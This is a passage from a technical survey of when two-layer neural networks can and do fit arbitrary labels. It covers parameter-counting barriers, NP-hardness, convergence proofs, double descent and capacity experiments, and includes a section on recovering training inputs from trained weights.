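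Boursier and Flammarion prove this failure for a positive-volume range of similar three-point data sets. It occurs at every width if the initial weights are below a certain scale, which does not depend on the width. A network with a million neurons would therefore also fail to fit the labels, despite having over a million parameters per label. At the end of training, the Jacobian has rank 2, while full rank for three examples would be 3.

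The regions where all active neurons agree may make up a tiny share of parameter space, but training from small weights leads straight to them, so we cannot predict where training will go by counting regions alone. The result also shows why the mean-field convergence proofs mentioned earlier assume a smooth activation and neurons whose weights remain spread out. Boursier and Flammarion do not determine how the critical initial scale depends on $n$ and $d$ for general data, so we cannot tell from the three-point example whether a typical training run on 1,000 arbitrary labels would fail in this way.

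### What worst-case hardness proves

Hardness theorems apply to every algorithm, not just gradient descent. They are about the problem of deciding whether a network of a given width can fit given data with zero error. If this problem is NP-hard, an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

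Soltanolkotabi and colleagues note that training is NP-hard even for very small networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this in 1988 for two hidden threshold neurons and a threshold output. They encoded the set splitting problem as training examples. This problem asks whether a set of items can be divided into two groups so that none of the subsets on a given list falls entirely within one group. Each item has its own input coordinate, and each subset is a point with 1s in its members' coordinates and 0s elsewhere. The network must accept the origin and every listed subset, but reject every single item.

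In the main case, the output neuron accepts an input only if both hidden neurons do. Each single item must then be rejected by one hidden neuron or the other, which divides the items into two groups. A neuron that accepts the origin but rejects every member of a subset must also reject the whole subset, because its weighted sum is linear. A network that classifies every example correctly therefore solves the puzzle. The network's width stays at two while the numbers of coordinates and examples grow.

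Surbhi Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that minimising the squared error of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with a single neuron. With two or more neurons, the problem remains NP-hard when an exact fit is known to exist.

Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues proved a still stronger result in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (2022). They showed that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network can fit given data is as hard as any problem in ∃R (the existential theory of the reals). This class consists of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and may be larger. Some data sets with rational inputs and labels require irrational weights for an exact fit. The proof uses networks with two inputs and two outputs, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the width.

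These hard instances must have fewer hidden neurons than examples, because with $n$ ReLU neurons the one-neuron-per-example construction quickly fits any labels on $n$ distinct inputs. In the networks that Bertschinger and colleagues use, each neuron has five parameters and each example has two label values, so the hard instances have fewer than 2.5 parameters per label value.

This range includes the representability barrier, but the instances are far from typical. Their inputs and labels are constructed to encode a particular puzzle or system of equations. Ding and colleagues remark that NP-hardness means only that some hard instance exists. It does not give the probability that a random labelling is hard, just as the existence of a bad local minimum does not give the probability that training reaches it.

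For typical inputs and real-valued labels, we already know at most widths whether an exact fit exists. In the running example, ReLU networks with up to 47 neurons can fit almost no labels, and those with 96 or more can fit all of them. Deciding whether a fit exists can therefore be hard on typical data only at widths from 48 to 95, and the worst-case theorems do not settle whether it is. At width 96, the method of ordered cuts finds an exact fit in polynomial time by solving 48 small linear systems, so computational hardness cannot explain why many convergence proofs require thousands or millions of neurons for this example.

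## Guarantees that rely on the structure of the data

The hardness results above concern data built to be difficult. Other proofs assume that the data are easy, and some require only a few dozen neurons. For arbitrary real labels, the representability barrier holds for any inputs. An assumption about the inputs alone can therefore allow fewer neurons, each with more input weights, but not fewer than $nK$ parameters. Getting below the barrier requires an assumption about the labels. All the results that follow are for networks with one output, so the barrier is at $P\approx n$.

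### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that gradient flow can reach zero error with about $\log n$ ReLU neurons when the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Their network has no biases and averages over its neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x).$$

Gradient flow trains both layers. Each neuron's output weight $v_j$ and hidden weight vector $w_j$ must start with $|v_j|\ge\lVert w_j\rVert$. The flow keeps $v_j^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ constant, so an output weight that starts larger than the norm of its hidden weight vector can never change sign. PyTorch's default starting weights almost never meet this condition, and Dana and colleagues give an example where training fails without it.

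The inputs must satisfy

$$\lVert G\rVert<\frac{\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\min_i|y_i|}{\max_i|y_i|}.$$

Here $G$ is the $n\times n$ matrix with off-diagonal entries $x_i\cdot x_k$ and zeros on the diagonal, and $\lVert G\rVert$ is its spectral norm. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, $G$ is zero and any nonzero labels work. For random inputs of length about 1, $\lVert G\rVert$ is about $2\sqrt{n/d}$, so labels of $\pm1$ require $d>4n^2$. If the largest label is ten times the smallest, the required $d$ is 100 times larger.

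Under these conditions, $4\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ neurons are enough for training to succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the random start.

The proof shows that at least one neuron stays on at every example. To see why this is enough, suppose the inputs are exactly orthogonal and have length 1. Then the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the hidden weights is diagonal, and its $i$th diagonal entry is $\frac1{m^2}\sum_jv_j^2$, summed over the neurons that are on at $x_i$. The kernel therefore has full rank as long as every example has a neuron on, and this remains true when $G$ is small enough.

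Now take an example with a positive label. Among the neurons with positive output weights, follow whichever has the largest weighted sum $w_j\cdot x_i$. If we speed up time by a factor of $m$, this sum changes at the rate

$$\frac{v_j}{n}\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sum_{k\ne i}(y_k-f(x_k))\,x_k\cdot x_i\Big],$$

where $k$ runs over the other examples at which the neuron is on. Those examples can push the weighted sum down, but the condition on $G$ keeps their combined effect below $\min_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2\,\min_i|y_i|$. If the weighted sum gets close to zero, the positive neurons contribute almost nothing at $x_i$, so $f(x_i)$ is at most slightly above zero. The example's own term is then at least about $y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, which outweighs the interference. The weighted sum rises again before it reaches zero.

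This bound on the interference also requires the initial root-mean-square error to be no larger than the largest label, a condition that Dana and colleagues do not state. Small initial outputs satisfy it, at least approximately, but a very large initial scale can violate it, so their claim that the theorem holds at any scale needs this qualification.

When training starts, each example also needs at least one neuron that is on at that input and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets each condition with probability one half, so the probability that none of the $m$ neurons meets both at a given example is $(3/4)^m$. For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring the chance that any example lacks such a neuron below 1%.

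For exactly orthogonal inputs, the number of neurons must also grow at least like $\log n$, because a neuron that is off at an input can never turn on there during training. Two neurons could fit the labels, one for the positive labels and one for the negative, but training from a random start would almost never reach that solution. Near-orthogonality also makes early alignment harmless, because the neurons do not all collapse onto one direction as they did in the three-point example.

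Dana and colleagues prove that the loss eventually falls exponentially at a rate of at least order $1/n$. The factor $1/n$ appears because averaging the loss over the examples divides each example's gradient by $n$. For orthogonal inputs and a fixed number of neurons, they prove that the rate is also at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rates occur when one neuron fits many labels, because its output weight must then grow, and a larger output weight speeds up training.

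The new proof needs few neurons but many parameters. With 1,000 labels of $\pm1$ and 4 million input coordinates, 41 neurons have 164 million parameters. In general $P$ is of order $n^2\log n$, so the overparameterisation $P/n$ is of order $n\log n$. This $P$ is slightly larger than in the smooth-activation guarantee of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, which needs about $n^2$ hidden weights. In the new proof, the excess parameters come from the number of input coordinates rather than the number of neurons. Unlike that guarantee, the new proof covers ReLU and allows the weights to move far from their starting values.

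The running example is well outside its scope, since 20 dimensions can hold at most 20 orthogonal inputs. In 2025, Dana and colleagues hoped to reduce the requirement on $d$ from order $n^2$ to order $n$, and their experiments suggest this is possible. With $d$ of order $n$, $\log n$ neurons would still have about $n\log n$ parameters, which is above the barrier.

### Linearly independent inputs

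Linear independence is a much weaker condition than near-orthogonality, and typical inputs satisfy it when $d\ge n$. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, uses linear independence to prove that gradient descent can fit every real labelling at any fixed width and depth. The activation must be smooth and strictly increasing with $\psi(0)=0$, like tanh. In a two-layer network, all hidden weights and biases start at zero, and all output weights start large and positive.

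Row $i$ of the Jacobian contains the vector $v_j\,\psi'(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)\,x_i$ for each neuron $j$. The slope $\psi'$ is never zero, so if $v_j\ne0$, neuron $j$'s vectors across the rows are nonzero multiples of linearly independent inputs and are also linearly independent. The Jacobian therefore has full rank if at least one output weight is nonzero, and by the full-rank criterion, any stationary point with such a weight has zero error.

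Large output weights stop training from reaching the exceptional points. Let $S$ be the average squared error, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest value of $\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2/S$ within distance $r$ of the start. Chatterjee proves convergence whenever $4S(\theta_0)<r^2\alpha$. The initial output is zero, so $S(\theta_0)$ is the average squared label, however large the output weights are. Since $\alpha$ grows like the square of the output weights, the condition holds once they are large enough. Large output weights therefore play the same role as the output scale $s$ in lazy training.

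A single neuron is enough for such a guarantee. For a tanh neuron and 1,000 orthogonal inputs of length 1 with labels of $\pm1$, Chatterjee's formula requires an output weight of about 303. With $d=1{,}000$ and an output bias, this network has 1,003 parameters, or 1.003 per label. A training guarantee for arbitrary real labels can hardly get closer to the barrier of one parameter per label.

The result is less surprising than that ratio suggests, because when $d\ge n$ a linear function can fit any labels, and gradient descent on ordinary linear regression finds one. With an output weight of 303, the tanh neuron only has to produce hidden values of about $\pm1/303$, where tanh is almost exactly linear.

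Chatterjee proves only that training from a standard random start succeeds with positive probability, for activations whose slopes stay between two positive constants. The proof requires every output weight to start at 2 or more. In a two-layer network with five neurons and the usual variance of $1/5$, each weight would have to be more than four standard deviations above zero. The chance that all five are is below $10^{-27}$. Training may succeed from other starting points, but the proof does not cover them.

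### Which exact fit training finds

When the inputs are orthogonal, a two-layer network can fit the labels exactly in many ways. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out which of these fits the network reaches when its starting weights are vanishingly small. They assume that the inputs have length 1 and that each neuron starts with $|v_j|=\lVert w_j\rVert$.

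A neuron can help to fit an example only if it is active on that example at initialisation and its output weight has the same sign as the label. While a neuron is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}$, where the sum is over the examples that it can help to fit and that the network has not yet fitted. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size quickly fits all of its examples. The loss then stays almost constant until the next neuron reaches that size. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining labels of its sign, so about $\log n$ neurons fit nearly all the labels.

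We can compare the resulting fits by their total weight, $\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$. A neuron that fits $k$ labels of $\pm1$ contributes $\sqrt k$. For 500 positive and 500 negative labels, the smallest possible total is $2\sqrt{500}$, or about 45, reached with two neurons. If each new neuron fitted exactly half of the remaining labels, the total would be about 108, or 2.4 times the minimum.

Town and colleagues prove that, for labels of $\pm1$, the total is at most five times the minimum with high probability when both classes are large. They cite earlier work showing that training almost never reaches the minimum unless the width is of order $2^n$.

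The total weight therefore grows like $\sqrt n$, the same order as the general lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues. With orthogonal inputs, the network doesn't need the large cancelling weights of their slab construction, but it uses more parameters. With $d=1{,}000$, a network of 41 neurons has about 41 parameters per label.

### Labels with a margin

An assumption about the labels can remove the need for so many input coordinates. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) studies binary classification with labels $\pm1$ and inputs of length 1. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights of a ReLU network, using the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$.

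They assume that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network can separate the classes with a margin $\gamma$. In other words, some small shift of the hidden weights must push every output towards its label by at least $\gamma$. Let $u(z)$ be the shift for a neuron whose starting weight vector is $z$, with the sign reversed if its output weight is negative. The shift must satisfy $\lVert u(z)\rVert\le1$ and

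$$y_i\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[u(z)\cdot x_i\;1_{\{z\cdot x_i>0\}}\big]\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for every }i,$$

where $z$ has independent standard normal coordinates.

A width of order $\big(\ln n+\ln^2(1/\epsilon)\big)/\gamma^8$ is then enough to reduce the average loss to $\epsilon$. A misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln2$, so an average below $(\ln2)/n$ means that the network classifies every example correctly. For a fixed margin, a width of order $(\ln n)^2$ is therefore enough to fit all $n$ labels.

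The theorem's constants are very large. Even with a margin of one half, the largest possible, it requires about 3 billion neurons to classify 1,000 examples correctly with 97% probability. The theorem is useful for showing how the width scales with $n$.

With random labels, the margin $\gamma$ is typically at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The margin is the smallest push, so it cannot exceed the average push, which is at most the length of the vector $\frac1n\sum_iy_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the gradient of the infinitely wide network's output at $x_i$. Each $\phi_i$ has length $1/\sqrt2$. Random signs make the terms mostly cancel, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{n/2}$ rather than the $n/\sqrt2$ it would have if they all pointed the same way. Dividing by $n$ gives the limit on $\gamma$. The width bound contains $1/\gamma^8$, so it typically grows at least like $n^4$.

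Even if only 1% of the labels are random and the rest follow a rule, we can apply the same argument to the random ones alone. The limit on $\gamma$ is then ten times higher but still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the required width still grows at least like $n^4$.

The theorem covers every labelling if no two inputs are parallel, because the margin $\gamma$ is then always positive. But for inputs that keep a fixed distance from one another and from one another's negatives, the general lower bound on $\gamma$ is only of order $1/n^3$. Putting this bound into the theorem gives a width of order $n^{24}$.

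Labels with a simple structure can have a much larger margin. In an example from Ji and Telgarsky, the first two coordinates are $(\pm1,0)$ for one class and $(0,\pm1)$ for the other. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates can each be $1$ or $-1$, and every input is scaled to length 1. The margin is at least $1/(60d)$, even though there are $2^d$ inputs.

If the training set contains all of them, $1/\gamma$ grows at most like $\log n$, and the number of parameters $P$ only like a power of $\log n$. For large enough $d$, this is far below the representability barrier. With the theorem's constants, however, $P$ drops below $n$ only at about $d=140$, when there are more than $10^{42}$ examples. A network built by hand needs only four ReLU neurons to compute $|x_1|-|x_2|$, which has the right sign on every input.

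Proofs that keep the weights near their starting values need a width that grows to some extent with $1/\gamma$. The same example includes four inputs that differ only in the first two coordinates. If $d\ge20$ and the width is at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$, then with probability at least one half no small shift of the hidden weights moves all four outputs toward the correct labels. Training might still succeed by moving the weights further, but these proofs would not cover that case.

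### A network built for one data set

*Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) gives a randomised algorithm that builds a network for a given two-class data set. The network's size depends on how the classes lie relative to each other, not on the number of examples.

The network has two hidden layers of threshold neurons. The algorithm draws random hyperplanes for the first layer until they separate every pair of inputs with opposite labels. The number of hyperplanes between two points is roughly proportional to the distance between them, so the first layer can be used to measure distance.

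The algorithm then picks a negative example and adds a second-layer neuron that turns on for every input closer to that example, by this measure, than the nearest positive example is. It repeats this with another negative example that doesn't yet turn on any second-layer neuron, until none is left. The network outputs the negative class whenever at least one second-layer neuron is on.

Dirksen and colleagues bound the network's size by covering each class with balls that are centred on some of the class's own points and are smaller near the other class, as in the 2026 result on convolutional networks. If ten balls cover the negative class, the second layer needs at most ten neurons, whether the class has a hundred examples or a million. The width of the first layer depends on the distance between the classes' centres, the logarithm of the number of balls, and how spread out the data are within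 each ball. If the data lie in a subspace of fixed dimension, for instance, none of these quantities has to grow with $n$. The same bounds prove that a finite network can classify two infinite sets.

With arbitrary labels, each example may need its own ball, and the bound on the second layer becomes $n/2$ neurons for classes of equal size. This is much worse than the roughly $n/d$ neurons of Baum's construction. The algorithm reaches this bound when labels alternate along a line, because the second layer then needs a neuron for every negative example.

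### What can hold below the barrier

Both the margin theorem and the covering construction allow $P<n$, but only for class labels that suit the inputs. For real labels, any guarantee of an exact fit below the barrier must restrict the labels to a set of zero volume. If the labels contain continuous noise, a guarantee below the barrier must allow some training error.

Class labels may allow smaller networks, because the VC bound requires only order $n/\log n$ parameters for a guarantee that covers every labelling, although no training guarantee described here works with so few. Below that level, a guarantee must exclude most labellings. In the running example, the earlier count of sign patterns implies that a guarantee for four ReLU neurons could cover at most about one labelling in 34 billion. Its proof would have to use some property that distinguishes those labellings from the rest.

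That restriction also allows such a theorem to predict performance on new data. Ji and Telgarsky prove that if the margin condition holds for the whole data distribution, about $1/(\gamma^4\epsilon^2)$ examples are enough for a test error of $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

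## Experiments on where trained networks stop fitting

For the running example, the theory leaves open whether ReLU networks with 48 to 95 neurons can fit typical real labels, while most proofs that training succeeds require thousands of neurons. Experiments can show where trained networks stop fitting the labels in practice, but the result depends on the labels, what counts as a fit and how long training runs.

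### Handwritten digits and the peak at $nK$ parameters

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained two-layer networks of increasing width on 4,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so there are 40,000 label values. Their networks also have a bias on each output, which gives

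$$P=785m+10(m+1)=795m+10.$$

This count passes 40,000 between 50 and 51 neurons. The networks began to fit the training labels at about that size, and the test error peaked there.

The crossing point is uncertain by a few neurons. At least 67 of the 784 pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the fit. Not counting those weights moves it to 55 neurons.

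The training procedure also changed at the expected threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, and the step size fell by 10% every 500 passes over the data. Training stopped once the network classified every image correctly, or after 6,000 passes. A network could therefore stop training while its squared loss was still above zero. Above the threshold, each network started from random weights and trained for 6,000 passes with a fixed step size. In a control experiment that used random starts at every width, the results were more scattered but the peak remained. The changes in step size and stopping rule could still have had an effect.

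This experiment used the true digits as labels, so it does not test arbitrary labels. The representability barrier also does not strictly apply, because the label table contains only zeros and ones. The result is an observation about squared-loss training on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues found the same threshold for small pictures of cats and dogs.

### Why test error peaks there

As the networks grow, the test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, and falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

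A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the model has $P$ independent, normally distributed features, and each of the $n$ labels contains independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Above the threshold, where many exact fits exist, take the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. On average, fitting the noise then adds the following amount to the squared test error:

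$$\sigma^2\,\frac{P}{n-P-1}\quad\text{for }P<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{P-n-1}\quad\text{for }P>n+1.$$

With 1,000 labels, this is about $\sigma^2$ at 500 parameters, $9\sigma^2$ at 900, $10\sigma^2$ at 1,100, $\sigma^2$ again at 2,000 and $0.11\sigma^2$ at 10,000. At the threshold there is only one exact fit, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise because the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is close to zero. With more parameters there are more exact fits, some with much smaller weights.

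Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a line and a fixed random hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The rescaled length of the output weight vector falls from about 695 with 40 neurons to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve becomes visibly smoother. When they trained such networks on 10,000 MNIST images, the peak came at 10,000 neurons. Each of the ten outputs then has its own 10,000 trained weights, so the number of trained parameters is again $nK$.

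In *Deep double descent*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later tied the peak to what a training procedure can fit rather than to the parameter count. They defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to $n$. A large network can therefore pass through the peak during training, and adding examples can increase a given network's test error by moving the peak to its size. Label noise raises the peak. Early stopping and penalties on large weights can hide it, which Belkin and colleagues suggest is one reason researchers had overlooked it.

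### A map of the linearised model

When a real network fails to fit its labels, it may be that no solution exists or that training did not find one. The linearised model rules out the second possibility, because fitting it means solving linear equations. In the simulation mentioned earlier, Montanari and Zhong fitted this model for many combinations of $n$ and $md$, with ten repetitions. The labels were a polynomial function of one projection of the input, plus noise.

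The kernel becomes invertible and the training error falls to zero at about $md/n=1$, which means 50 neurons for 1,000 examples. The map shows no sign of the extra logarithmic factors in the theorem.

If a ReLU network with several times as many hidden weights as labels fails to fit inputs like these, the failure therefore probably arises during training.

The test error of the linearised model peaked along the line $md\approx n$ and fell when they added either neurons or examples. As the width grew, it approached the error of the infinitely wide kernel, but it stayed well above zero even with 4,304 examples. According to their theory, when $n$ lies between $d^2=400$ and $d^3=8{,}000$, the model can learn only the parts of the target up to degree two, so it misses the fifth of the target's variance that is of degree four.

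### Narrow networks that get stuck

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary training in a case where an exact fit certainly exists. They drew 1,000 random inputs with 200 coordinates and trained tanh networks with between 20 and 1,200 neurons. Their existence theorem requires only ten neurons for data of this size. Even the narrowest network has 4,020 parameters, about four per label.

The labels were $(x_1+\dots+x_{200})^2$, where $x_1,\dots,x_{200}$ are the coordinates of one input. Although this rule is simple, the networks cannot represent it at any width and have to memorise the values instead. They have no biases and tanh is an odd function, so changing the sign of an input changes the sign of the output but leaves the label unchanged.

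The experiments ran gradient descent with momentum for two million steps and used seven step sizes for each setting. When the network was narrow, ordinary training failed, ending at points where the loss was still large and the smallest singular value of the Jacobian was close to zero. This fits the full-rank criterion, so these runs had apparently become stuck or nearly stuck.

Their constrained method, which uses a mirrored start and keeps the hidden weights near it, reached a low loss at every width. The same constraint on an ordinary network's hidden weights did not work when the permitted region and the width were both small. That region may have contained no exact fit, or training may have got stuck on its boundary. The mirrored start and the paired output weights are therefore essential to the method.

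They also applied the method to CIFAR-10 with random labels. With 1,024 ReLU neurons, or roughly six parameters per label value, it reached 99.31% training accuracy, and with 2,048 it reached 99.84%. The tanh networks did slightly worse, at 98.72% and 99.27%. They did not run ordinary training for comparison, but in 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used it to reach 99.34% with only 512 neurons, on slightly smaller images. It is therefore still unproven that the constrained method has an advantage on random labels.

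### A sharp limit for random real labels

Dana and colleagues ran the most direct test of training on arbitrary real labels. They drew the labels independently of the inputs, with absolute values between 1 and 2 and either sign. Each input was a 100-dimensional vector with a random direction and a length between 1 and 2. They trained 500 ReLU networks without biases, 25 for each number of examples $n$, with $n$ ranging from 2,500 to 3,500.

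Training usually succeeded with up to about 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. The paper's width formula gives 39 neurons for $n=3{,}000$ examples, or 3,939 parameters (1.3 per label). Its convergence theorem, by comparison, covers at most four random inputs in 100 dimensions.

They counted a run as successful once the sum of squared errors fell below about 1. The squared labels add up to about 7,000, so this fit is close but not exact. They argue that training must then converge to zero loss, but their argument relies on nearly orthogonal inputs, and 3,000 inputs in 100 dimensions are far from orthogonal.

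Just above the threshold, the failed runs ended with up to 0.6% of their initial loss. When $n=3{,}000$, an average example accounts for 0.03% of the initial loss, so 0.6% corresponds to about 18 examples, although Dana and colleagues describe these runs as fitting all but one example.

Some runs that failed just above the threshold might also have succeeded with more training steps. The training budget was set by a formula that suits orthogonal inputs, which gives about 1,500 steps at $n=3{,}000$. In the Gaussian model of the Jacobian used earlier, cutting the slowest-shrinking part of the error 1,000-fold takes about 1,200 steps at 2,900 examples and 1,900 at 3,100. The comparison is rough because real Jacobians are not Gaussian and success here did not require so large a cut.

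Dana and colleagues then varied the dimension $d$ and the width separately. With 30 neurons and $d$ between 10 and 100, the threshold grew in proportion to $d$. With $d=30$ and between 50 and 400 neurons, the threshold grew more slowly than the width, but they could not tell whether it grew logarithmically or as a power of the width with an exponent below one.

This is why they distinguish the convergence threshold from the existence threshold. The number of labels that some network can fit grows in proportion to $md$. If the number that training can fit grows more slowly with $m$, then wide networks must have exact solutions that training does not find.

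At 39 neurons, the argument is less conclusive. Parameter counting shows that these networks can fit at most 3,900 labels, while the method of ordered cuts guarantees a fit for about 1,900, and only if the neurons have biases. The measured threshold of 3,000 lies between the two, so training fits more labels than any construction described here guarantees. A failure at 3,100 could mean either that no solution exists or that training did not find one.

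### Examples per parameter in larger networks

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured the capacity of a wide range of networks using effective model complexity, the size of the largest sample that a network could fit. They trained each network on a small sample and, if it classified every example correctly, started again from new random weights with a larger sample. If it failed, they tried three more random starts.

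They also checked that each run had reached a minimum by requiring a small gradient, no decrease in the loss for ten passes, and no direction in which the loss clearly curved downward. These checks make it unlikely that training ended too early, but they do not show whether a failed network could have fit the labels exactly with different parameters.

Most of the experiments used images with ten or more classes, including a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and vision transformers (which split an image into patches and relate them to one another). Capacity on random labels grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters but stayed below one example per parameter. The table gives the main comparisons.

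| Comparison | With true labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks against the other two types | Convolutional networks fit the most, sometimes more examples than they have parameters | Convolutional networks still fit the most |
| Extra depth against extra width | Depth adds more capacity per parameter | The same |
| Stochastic against full-batch gradient descent | Stochastic fits more | The advantage disappears |
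| More classes | Fewer examples fit | More examples fit |

Shampoo, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature information, fitted about as many examples as stochastic gradient descent. ReLU networks fitted more examples than tanh networks did.

These figures count examples, not label values. A ten-output network at the representability barrier has ten parameters per example, so training is not necessarily wasteful when a network fits fewer examples than it has parameters. In one test, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues stored each weight of a convolutional network in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. The network fitted a quarter as many randomly labelled examples as it had parameters, or 2.5 label values per parameter. It could fit more than one label value per parameter because these are class labels.

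That network used 32 bits of weights for each example, while a random label from ten classes contains about 3.3 bits. It therefore stored about a tenth of the label information that its weights could in principle hold.

The networks fitted more examples when there were more classes, which also suggests that storage was not the limit. A random label contains more information when there are more classes, so a network that had run out of storage should have fitted fewer examples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that with few classes, random labels force the network to put many dissimilar images in the same class, which goes against its natural tendencies. A network with more outputs also has more output weights, which may explain part of the effect.

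Networks whose capacity rose more when true labels replaced random ones also had smaller gaps between training and test performance. The correlation between the rise in capacity and this gap was $-0.93$ for convolutional networks and $-0.87$ for fully connected ones.

### Measuring how closely outputs follow labels

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, measure a network's flexibility without looking for a threshold. They change one example's label, retrain the network and record how much the output for that example changes. They then divide the change in output by the change in the label. The sum of these ratios over all examples is the generalised degrees of freedom.

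For ordinary linear regression with no more parameters than examples, the total equals the number of parameters. For a network that memorises every label, each output changes by exactly as much as its label, so the total is $n$. The measure therefore shows how close a network is to memorising its data, even when the fit is imperfect.

The experiments used two-layer networks with 2, 5 or 10 hidden neurons and yes-or-no labels. One typical setting had 200 examples and a network with three inputs, five hidden neurons and 26 parameters. When the network described the data poorly, the measure stayed stable, while a cross-validation estimate varied much more. Networks this small, trained with a penalty on large weights, are far from memorising 200 labels, so these experiments do not test the barrier.

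### When the training inputs become recoverable

A network with many more parameters than labels can also reveal its training inputs. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied networks with a fixed random hidden layer, in which only the $P$ output weights are trainable. When training starts from zero, gradient descent produces output weights of the form

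$$v=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\varphi(x_i),$$

where $\varphi(x_i)$ is the list of hidden values for input $x_i$. Someone who knows $v$ and the hidden layer can look for inputs and coefficients that satisfy this equation. If the inputs have a known length, each one has $d-1$ unknown coordinates and one unknown coefficient, so there are $dn$ unknowns in all. The equation has $P$ components, which suggests that recovery becomes possible when $P$ exceeds $dn$.

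Iurada and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, with 3,072 values per picture. The network fitted the labels from $P=100$, but the reconstruction error fell only once $P$ exceeded roughly $dn$, or about 307,000. When $P$ was ten times $dn$, the recovered pictures looked the same as the originals, although with ReLU some came out as negatives.

Their theorem applies when $P is well above $dn$ and $n$ is at most proportional to $d$. Under these conditions, if the hidden values of $n$ candidate inputs span those of the training inputs, every candidate must lie close to a training input. For two training inputs, they also prove that the candidates cannot both be copies of the same training input. They have not proved that their search always finds such candidates, but it did in the experiments.

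The method also worked on ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. For these networks, Iurada and colleagues count only the output weights. For ten CIFAR-10 images and ten outputs, the number of output weights exceeds $dn$ when the network has more than 3,072 neurons. A network of about that width has roughly 9.5 million parameters in total, around 300 times $dn$. The experiments therefore do not show that inputs become recoverable in fully trained networks as soon as the total $P$ passes $dn$. The attack also requires the trained weights of every layer and the starting weights of the last one.

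In the running example, $dn$ is 20,000, so the output layer would need more than 20,000 neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee for smooth activations scales to about 50,000 neurons. A network large enough for that guarantee might therefore also be large enough for its training inputs to be reconstructed, although the reconstruction theorem does not apply to the running example, which has too many examples per dimension.

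Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover the whole data set when the number of parameters $P$ is below $dn$. With a fixed number of bits per value, that few parameters cannot contain enough information to specify $dn$ input coordinates. A few unusual examples might still be recoverable.

### A protocol for measuring the threshold

A network can fail to fit the labels because no solution exists or because training didn't find one. None of these experiments fully distinguishes the two causes across the range of widths where either is possible. The following protocol for the running example would come closer to doing so.

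1. Draw 1,000 inputs with 20 normally distributed coordinates, and draw one real label for each from a normal distribution, independently of the inputs.
2. Train ReLU networks with between 40 and 200 neurons. Include every width from 44 to 52 and from 92 to 100, around the two theoretical limits.
3. At each width, use at least 20 random starts with fresh labels, and try five step sizes that span a factor of 100. Keep the procedure the same on both sides of the expected threshold.
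4. Stop when the gradient is tiny compared with the error, not after a fixed number of steps, because training near the barrier can be extremely slow.
5. At the end, compute the error vector $e$, the gradient $J^{\top}e$ and all the singular values of the $1{,}000\times22m$ Jacobian.

The smallest singular value $\sigma$ helps interpret the result, because a tiny gradient implies a tiny error if $\sigma$ is well above zero. The possible outcomes are as follows.

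| Error | Gradient | Jacobian | Width | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Not small | Any | Any | Training has not finished |
| Large | Near zero | Rank-deficient | Up to 47 | Almost no labels have an exact fit |
| Large | Near zero | Rank-deficient | 48 to 95 | Undecided |
| Large | Near zero | Rank-deficient | 96 or more | An exact fit exists and training missed it |
| Tiny | Near zero | Full rank | 48 or more | An exact fit probably lies nearby |

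For unfinished runs, solving $J\,\Delta\theta=-e$ at each step can help, because a small eigenvalue slows this method much less than it slows gradient descent. For the last row, where an exact fit "probably" exists, the earlier condition $4L\lVert e\rVert\le\sigma^2$ can be used to prove that it does. If the condition holds at the final weights of a smooth network, gradient flow from those weights reaches zero error. With ReLU, the weights must also stay in a region where no neuron switches on or off at a training input.

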